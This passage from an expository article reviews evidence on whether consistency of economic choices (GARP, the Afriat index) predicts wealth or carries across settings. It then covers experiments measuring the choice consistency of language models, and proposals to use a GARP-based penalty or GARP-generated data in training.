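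The link is much harder to see in the raw data. When Choi and colleagues split the households in half by age-adjusted score, the more consistent half had on average only €4,260, or about 3 percent, more wealth, and the margin of error was several times larger than this difference. The choice of index also matters somewhat. In their appendix, each additional choice that fitted the Houtman–Maks index's consistent set was associated with about 7 percent more wealth. With a version of Varian's index that depends on the worst choice, the link was significant only at the 10 percent level.

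### Does consistency make people richer?

Even a solid correlation could arise because some other trait makes people both consistent and wealthy. Choi and colleagues reasoned that, if so, controlling for something related to that trait should weaken the correlation. They controlled for household income from earlier years, tolerance for risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live, and the estimate hardly changed.

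This is good evidence only if the added measures are good. Past income probably is a good measure, and adding it lowered the estimate only slightly. But risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan had no statistically significant relationship with wealth in these data. Adding a variable that barely predicts wealth will rarely change the estimate much, even if the trait it is supposed to measure is important.

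A short test of cognitive reflection made more difference. When Choi and colleagues included it, the estimated effect of the Houtman–Maks index fell by about a fifth. The test has three questions with tempting wrong answers, such as the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball (the answer is five cents). Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth. A fuller intelligence test might have reduced the estimated effect of the index further.

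Wealth could also make people's choices more consistent, since people with savings get more practice at comparing investments, which is what the experiment asked them to do. The survey measured wealth and consistency at about the same time, so it can't rule this out.

Choi and colleagues looked for decisions that might connect the score to wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law strongly favored homeowners with mortgages. Some of the wealth gap may therefore come from the single decision to buy a home. But wealthier people can also buy homes more easily, so this doesn't establish whether owning a home leads to wealth or the reverse.

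The mirrored-data test is stricter than the ordinary Afriat index because it also detects choices that are consistent but clearly bad. Once the regression included the ordinary index, the mirrored score had no detectable relationship with wealth. A stricter test might be expected to predict wealth better if the score measures good decision-making, but Choi and colleagues interpret the mirrored score as a noisier measure of the same ability. The estimate was too imprecise to conclude much more.

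There is some support from Iceland, where Carvalho, Olafsson and Silverman (2024), in *Misfortune and Mistake*, linked choice experiments to bank records and found that people who took out high-cost loans made lower-quality decisions in the experiments. This is also a correlation, but it involves a financial behavior that is often expensive.

The Dutch study makes a causal effect plausible but doesn't establish one. The consistency score also seems to measure something other than ordinary intelligence. Among the 467 Dutch participants who took the cognitive reflection test, test scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the Afriat index. *The Development Gap in Economic Rationality of Future Elites* (Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues, 2023) compared students at elite universities in the United States and Africa. Most students in both groups were fairly consistent. The Americans scored higher,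 but the gap was much smaller than on a standard test of cognitive ability.

### Attempts to change the score

Experiments can avoid the problem of hidden traits by changing people's circumstances at random. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality*, studied a program in Malawi that gave randomly chosen secondary-school girls a year of financial support. The program reduced absence and dropout. Four years later, girls who had received support made more consistent choices than the others, even after the researchers accounted for changes in cognitive and other skills.

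More schooling doesn't always have this effect. England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, so people born just after the cutoff had to stay in school longer than those born just before it. Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, gave about 2,700 people born around that date 25 choices between risky portfolios. The reform had raised qualifications and incomes, but they found no effect on the quality of decisions. An extra year may matter more to a girl in Malawi who would otherwise miss school than to an English teenager who already had ten years of it. The English participants were also middle-aged when tested, so any early advantage could have faded.

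Temporary strain seems to have little effect on how consistent people's choices are. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. Those still waiting for their pay had less money, but their decisions were no less consistent. In *Cortisol Meets GARP* (2020), Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues induced stress by having participants put a hand in ice-cold water. Stress hormones rose, but consistency didn't fall and, if anything, was slightly higher immediately afterward.

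Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load*, asked people to keep a number in memory while they chose from budgets. The memory task made them worse at reasoning problems but did not change any of the consistency measures, although the experiment was large enough to detect a small effect.

These results could mean that consistency is a stable trait, or that the task requires very little thought. Someone who always puts everything in the cheaper account satisfies GARP perfectly without needing any working memory. Choi and colleagues point out that people may adopt simple rules because a problem is complex, in which case the preferences their choices reveal may not be their true ones.

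In a drug experiment by Chung and colleagues, reboxetine improved many measures of consistency, which suggests that a temporary change can still affect how consistently people choose. If a drug can temporarily raise someone's score, the score depends partly on attention at the time. But the 160 volunteers were divided among four treatments, with only about 40 people in each group, so this result needs replication.

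### The same people in different settings

A trait should also produce similar scores when researchers measure the same person twice. *On the Reliability of Individual Economic Rationality Measurements* (Nitsch et al., 2022) tested this by repeating budget tasks with the same participants. It found that the scores were at best moderately reliable and warned against treating them as a fixed characteristic of a person.

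The Dutch panel allows a similar comparison, because 624 of the people in the portfolio experiment had also taken part in a different experiment on risk, in which they chose from lists of gambles. Another team had used those choices to estimate how often each person chose at random. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.18 between the two measures of decision quality, although both experiments involved small gambles for money.

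Mingshi Chen and colleagues compared people's choices in an experiment with their real shopping. They obtained purchase records from a chain with more than 400 supermarkets in southern China and identified 6,144 regular shoppers, of whom 1,055 agreed to take part in an experiment at a nearby store. Each participant made 22 choices like those in the Dutch study, except that everyone faced the same budgets and picked from 11 points on each budget line. The researchers then calculated the same people's consistency from two years of monthly spending on meat and vegetables.

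The average Afriat index was almost the same in the experiment (0.941) as in the supermarket (0.946). But the rank correlation between people's scores in the two settings was −0.01, so one score did not help predict the other. For the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.05.

To test whether the type of decision was responsible, Chen and colleagues invited another 302 shoppers to complete three laboratory tasks: the risk task, dividing money with a stranger, and dividing 50 yuan between ham and tomatoes. The researchers also compared supermarket scores across food categories and across years.

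| Afriat scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | −0.01 |
| Risk task and sharing task | 0.41 |
| Risk task and laboratory food task | 0.31 |
| Sharing task and laboratory food task | 0.25 |
| Supermarket, different food categories | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Supermarket, different pairs of years | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Consistency therefore carried over to some extent between laboratory tasks. This fits the data from Malawi, in which Chen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.51 between choices about risk and choices about when to receive money. Most of the 302 participants shopped too rarely for a useful supermarket score, so the study could not compare the same person's food choices in the laboratory and in the store.

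Chen and colleagues also didn't find the Dutch pattern of group differences. In their regressions, neither score was significantly related to income, education or age. By contrast, the American supermarket study that introduced the money pump index found more inconsistency among poorer households. The Chinese sample was less varied than the Dutch one, though, since 80 percent of the participants were women and three-quarters were born between 1970 and 1989.

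### Noise, power or different skills

Random choosers averaged 0.847 on the supermarket budgets, well below the real shoppers, so a weak test is unlikely to be hiding a real relationship with the laboratory score. The correlation was still zero when Chen and colleagues subtracted each shopper's random benchmark from the actual supermarket score.

Noise is a more serious concern, because one careless choice can ruin an otherwise good Afriat score. Supermarket scores have other sources of error too, since researchers must combine many products into "meat" and "vegetables" and work out an average price for each. The permutation test of Cherchye and colleagues distinguished 77 percent of the shoppers from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23 percent in the supermarket.

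A rough calculation suggests how much noise could explain. Random error in two measures reduces the correlation between them:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same people. For the supermarket scores, the comparison across years suggests a reliability of about 0.15. For the laboratory scores, 0.4 is a cautious guess, since scores on two different tasks had a correlation of about that size. Even if the same skill determined both the supermarket and laboratory scores, the expected correlation between them would be only √(0.15 × 0.4), or about 0.24.

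A high correlation was therefore unlikely. But with 1,055 people, a true correlation of 0.24 would almost certainly have produced a clearly positive estimate, and the estimate was −0.01. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this, unless the supermarket scores are even less reliable than 0.15 implies. They may be, because shoppers who face easy budgets in one pair of years may also face them in the next, which would make their scores stable for reasons unrelated to skill.

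Another result from Chen and colleagues counts against noise as the full explanation. They measured how closely a standard utility function fitted each person's choices. The supermarket results were considerably more stable from year to year on this measure than on GARP, but their correlation with the laboratory results was still only 0.04.

Some violations are also systematic. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, had people divide money with someone else on 41 budgets, then looked for prices at which each person's inconsistent choices would have been consistent. For most people, these prices were less extreme than the real ones, as if they had reacted too little to very high and very low prices. People with identical scores on the usual indices could show quite different patterns.

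Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency involves several skills. Buying vegetables is a routine task that people learn by repetition, while dividing tokens between two accounts is a new and abstract problem. People who shopped on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.02 higher, but shopping frequency was not significantly related to laboratory scores. People who did better on an intelligence test made fewer dominated choices in the laboratory, but were no more consistent in the supermarket. Skill may not fully explain frequent shoppers' higher scores, since monthly averages based on more purchases are likely to be more accurate.

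People also became more consistent with practice during the experiment. The average index rose from 0.967 in the first half of the risk task to 0.981 in the second. Among the 302 people who did three tasks in random order, the correlation between the last two was 0.35, compared with 0.28 between the first task and either of the others. Some of the early inconsistency probably came from people still learning what to do.

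The correlations between laboratory tasks may exaggerate how general the skill is, because all three tasks used a similar screen. About a quarter of participants chose options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 percent also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the others. Someone who applies one rule to every screen will get similar scores on all of them, even though the rule doesn't help with choices in a supermarket.

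A single score is therefore a poor guide to how well someone chooses in other settings. Scores can still be useful for comparing large groups, because random errors tend to average out, so doubts about individual scores don't undermine the result from Malawi. Random errors also tend to weaken correlations, so if the link between consistency and wealth is real, the Dutch study may have underestimated it.

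## Evidence from language models

Economists also give budget tasks to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers can repeat a test far more often than they could with people. But they first have to decide which answers to treat as coming from the same agent.

### What counts as one agent

In a typical experiment, the researcher sends the model a message giving it a budget of 100 points to spend on two goods and stating how many units of each good one point buys. The model replies with how it would divide the points. After 25 rounds at different prices, the researcher calculates the Afriat index of the model's choices, as they would for a human participant.

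A human participant is the same person in all 25 rounds, but a model can answer as a nurse or as a banker, depending on its instructions. There is no obvious reason for the nurse's choices to be consistent with the banker's. Andrews therefore suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch.

Chance also affects a language model's choices, because the model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If the same question can get different answers, combining answers from separate conversations may be like pooling the purchases of 30 Denver households. The pooled record can be inconsistent even if each conversation is consistent. If all 25 rounds take place in one conversation, the model can read its previous answers and repeat what it did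 before. A high score then shows consistency within that conversation, which may not carry over to the next one.

Researchers have not settled on one procedure for running these experiments on language models. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments, not all of them about budgets. They differed in sampling temperature, in whether they assigned the model a role, and in whether they offered a fixed list of answers. Models sometimes refuse to choose or give an unusable answer, and only four of the twelve reported how often this happened.

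### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

Yiting Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first study of this kind on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, payments today and in a month, money for the model and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. Each version had 25 budgets and ran 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions.

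Two variations then changed the format of the task. The first kept the same budgets but gave the number of points that one unit cost, instead of the number of units that one point bought. The second had the model choose from a list of 11 bundles on the budget line. The table shows average Afriat indices.

| Goods | People, original task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, original task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, reworded prices | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 11 options |
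|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self and other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the original task, the model was more consistent than people in every domain, and almost every simulated random chooser violated GARP. Both format changes made the model and people less consistent, but the model's scores fell further.

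The rewording also disrupted how the model responded to prices. On the original task, it nearly always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, with average rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. After the rewording, the correlation was −0.05 for risky assets and 0.27 for sharing money, so when sharing money the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever payment had become more expensive.

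### Newer models and assigned roles

Wang and colleagues gave two of these tasks to four later models, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs.

| Model version | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-2024-11-20 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Averages in human experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

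The two small models, Llama and Qwen, scored lower when they had to answer all 25 questions at once, and also when they had to choose from a list of options. Asking all the questions at once had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

Wang and colleagues also assigned the models roles that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. No role had a detectable effect on any model's consistency. By contrast, Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that OpenAI's o1-mini was much less consistent when assigned a specialty. Two versions without a specialty had average Afriat indices of 0.916 and 0.850. The average was 0.298 when the model was told to act as an economist and 0.127 when it was told to act as a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialization makes a model less rational.

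Those low scores need checking before anyone relies on them. Random choosers averaged 0.659 on the budgets of the Dutch study, so an agent that ignored prices should score far above 0.127 on similar budgets. To score that low, an agent has to turn down a bundle that it later chooses and that costs only about an eighth of its budget. A role or an error in processing the answers might cause this. Wen's table also lists GPT-3.5's average as 0.873, whereas Yiting Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in every domain of their main test.

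### A perfect score from a simple rule

A near-perfect score doesn't show that a model weighed one good against the other. Suppose one point buys two units of good A or one unit of good B. Here are four simple ways to divide 100 points, where g and h are the quantities of A and B.

| Rule | Units of A and B | Utility function that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | 200 and 0 | g + h |
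| Spend the same number of points on each | 100 and 50 | g × h |
| Spend in proportion to units per point | 133 and 33 | √g + √h |
| Buy the same number of units of each | 67 and 67 | the smaller of g and h |

An agent that always follows one of these rules has an Afriat index of 1 at any prices, and following the rule requires no information about what the goods are.

GPT-3.5's choices on the original task resemble the third rule. Yiting Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions that rank bundles by αg^ρ + (1 − α)h^ρ, where g and h are the quantities of the two goods. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains and ρ was between 0.466 and 0.520, while people's ρ ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. If both parameters are 0.5, the best bundle at prices p and q has g/h = (q/p)². The points spent on the two goods are then in the ratio pg/(qh) = q/p, which is the ratio of the units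 that one point buys.

The model divided money between itself and a stranger much as it divided points between meat and tomatoes. It seems more likely that the model used a single rule for dividing points than that it had the same tastes in all four domains. But the fitted values are averages over many runs and don't prove that the model calculated proportions.

Reliance on a rule could also make wording matter. For example, an agent might put all its points on the good with the larger number next to it. If the numbers are units per point, it always buys the cheaper good and its index is 1. If they are points per unit, it always buys the more expensive one. At prices of 1 and 2 it buys 50 units of the second good, and when the prices are reversed it buys 50 units of the first. Its index is then 0.5, because each time the other bundle would have cost half its budget.

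GPT-3.5 was less regular than this. Yiting Chen and colleagues suspect that when the wording was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". But an agent that always split its points equally would satisfy GARP, so the model can't have done so consistently.

Andrews points out that with two goods and few budgets, the test may be too easy for training, and that researchers can cheaply ask models about more complicated problems. But adding goods won't expose every simple rule, since spending an equal share on each of ten goods also satisfies GARP.

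### Moral questions

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models on a harder problem. The models answered five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 combinations of answers. A different linear constraint limited the available combinations in each round, so changing one answer could require changing another. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same menus, using a test similar to the permutation test of Cherchye and colleagues.

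No model satisfied GARP exactly, but seven were more consistent than 95 percent of the random data sets:

- Mixtral 8x22B
- Llama 3.2 (1B)
- Llama 3 (70B)
- Qwen 1.5 Chat (110B)
- GPT-4 (preview version 0125)
- Claude 3 Sonnet (version 20240229)
- Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental version 0827)

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed. Seven passed, which is clearly more, but some of them may still have done so by chance. The other 32 aren't necessarily erratic, because a random menu of 100 combinations may not include the one a consistent model would prefer.

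A simple rule could also produce these results. For the models that passed, the estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always looked for the most neutral combination would seem to have stable moral preferences. Seror warns that the consistency may be surface-level mimicry of how people write about morality.

### Coherent rankings and irrelevant features

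A useful decision maker should also ignore features of a question that don't matter, such as the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this separately from coherence. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, each described by the mean and standard deviation of its return. The choices involved no budgets, so these are not GARP tests. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

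All twelve models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects, and their rankings were mostly transitive. The table gives scores for five of the models, where 1 is the best score.

| Model version | Transitivity | Identical options | Adding a bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
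| GPT-4o-2024-08-06 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

For the second score, A and B were the same portfolio. A model gets 1 if it is equally likely to pick either letter and 0 if it always picks the same one. Always picking A makes no difference when the portfolios are identical, but the same bias can decide a close choice between different ones. To remove the bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged the results before testing transitivity. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to the corrected rankings, and someone who asks each question only once may get less consistent answers.

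The last score measures how much the odds of choosing one portfolio over another change when the menu also includes a third portfolio that is worse than both. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r), so a score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to one third of their original value. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences varied more.

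Coherent models can also differ in their preferences. Buchanan and Foster estimated that every model was risk averse, but to different degrees. By their estimates, GPT-4o would prefer a portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent to one with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent. Qwen 3 (8B) would prefer the riskier portfolio.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied medical decisions by GPT-5 Thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. They used the answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to each kind of error. For example, if missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model that can't defer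 should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above one in five.

The models' decisions fitted such costs substantially, though not perfectly. But all the models had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions and adopting different costs when instructed to. Asking a model about its goals is therefore a poor substitute for studying its choices.

### Penalizing inconsistency during training

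Andrews proposes evaluating and training models with a penalty equal to one minus the Afriat index. A developer would give the model a role and a series of budgets, calculate the index of its choices, and add the penalty to the other quantities that training tries to reduce. In the running example, the penalty would be 0.2. With random prices, a tie is very unlikely to hide a violation. The developer could repeat the process with grocery shopping, retirement savings or the division of time between tasks.

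The penalty is appealing because nobody has to label the right answers. It depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with one another.

Andrews stresses that a coherent model may still pursue terrible objectives, just as a consistent consumer can waste most of their money. Andrews therefore intends the penalty to complement other training signals. Buchanan and Foster illustrate how little coherence restricts a model's aims. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious. Both versions learned their targets accurately and had transitivity scores above 0.95.

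A model can also bring the penalty to zero by spending an equal share on every good, which is consistent but ignores what its user wants. Because Afriat's index depends on the worst cycle, small improvements to choices outside that cycle don't reduce the penalty.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object that the penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways and that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it. They cite the evidence that people's Afriat scores are unreliable, although developers can measure a model many more times than they can measure a person.

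### Using GARP to predict people's choices

Aguiar and Kashaev use GARP to generate training data for a model that predicts what people will buy. This doesn't test whether the model's own choices are consistent. They further trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers, on 40,000 simulated consumers. For each consumer, a program repeatedly drew prices and a random division of the budget among three goods. It kept a purchase only if that purchase and those already kept together satisfied GARP, and it stopped when it had 50.

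They then tested the forecasts on the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets. The model saw a person's first 35 choices and the upcoming prices, and predicted the next choices. With the additional training, its average error was 31 percent lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17 to 18 percent lower over the next five, ten or fifteen.

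Examples of perfectly consistent consumers helped to predict people's choices even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Some of the improvement may have come from the budget constraint, because the simulated purchases also taught the model that spending more on one good leaves less for the others.
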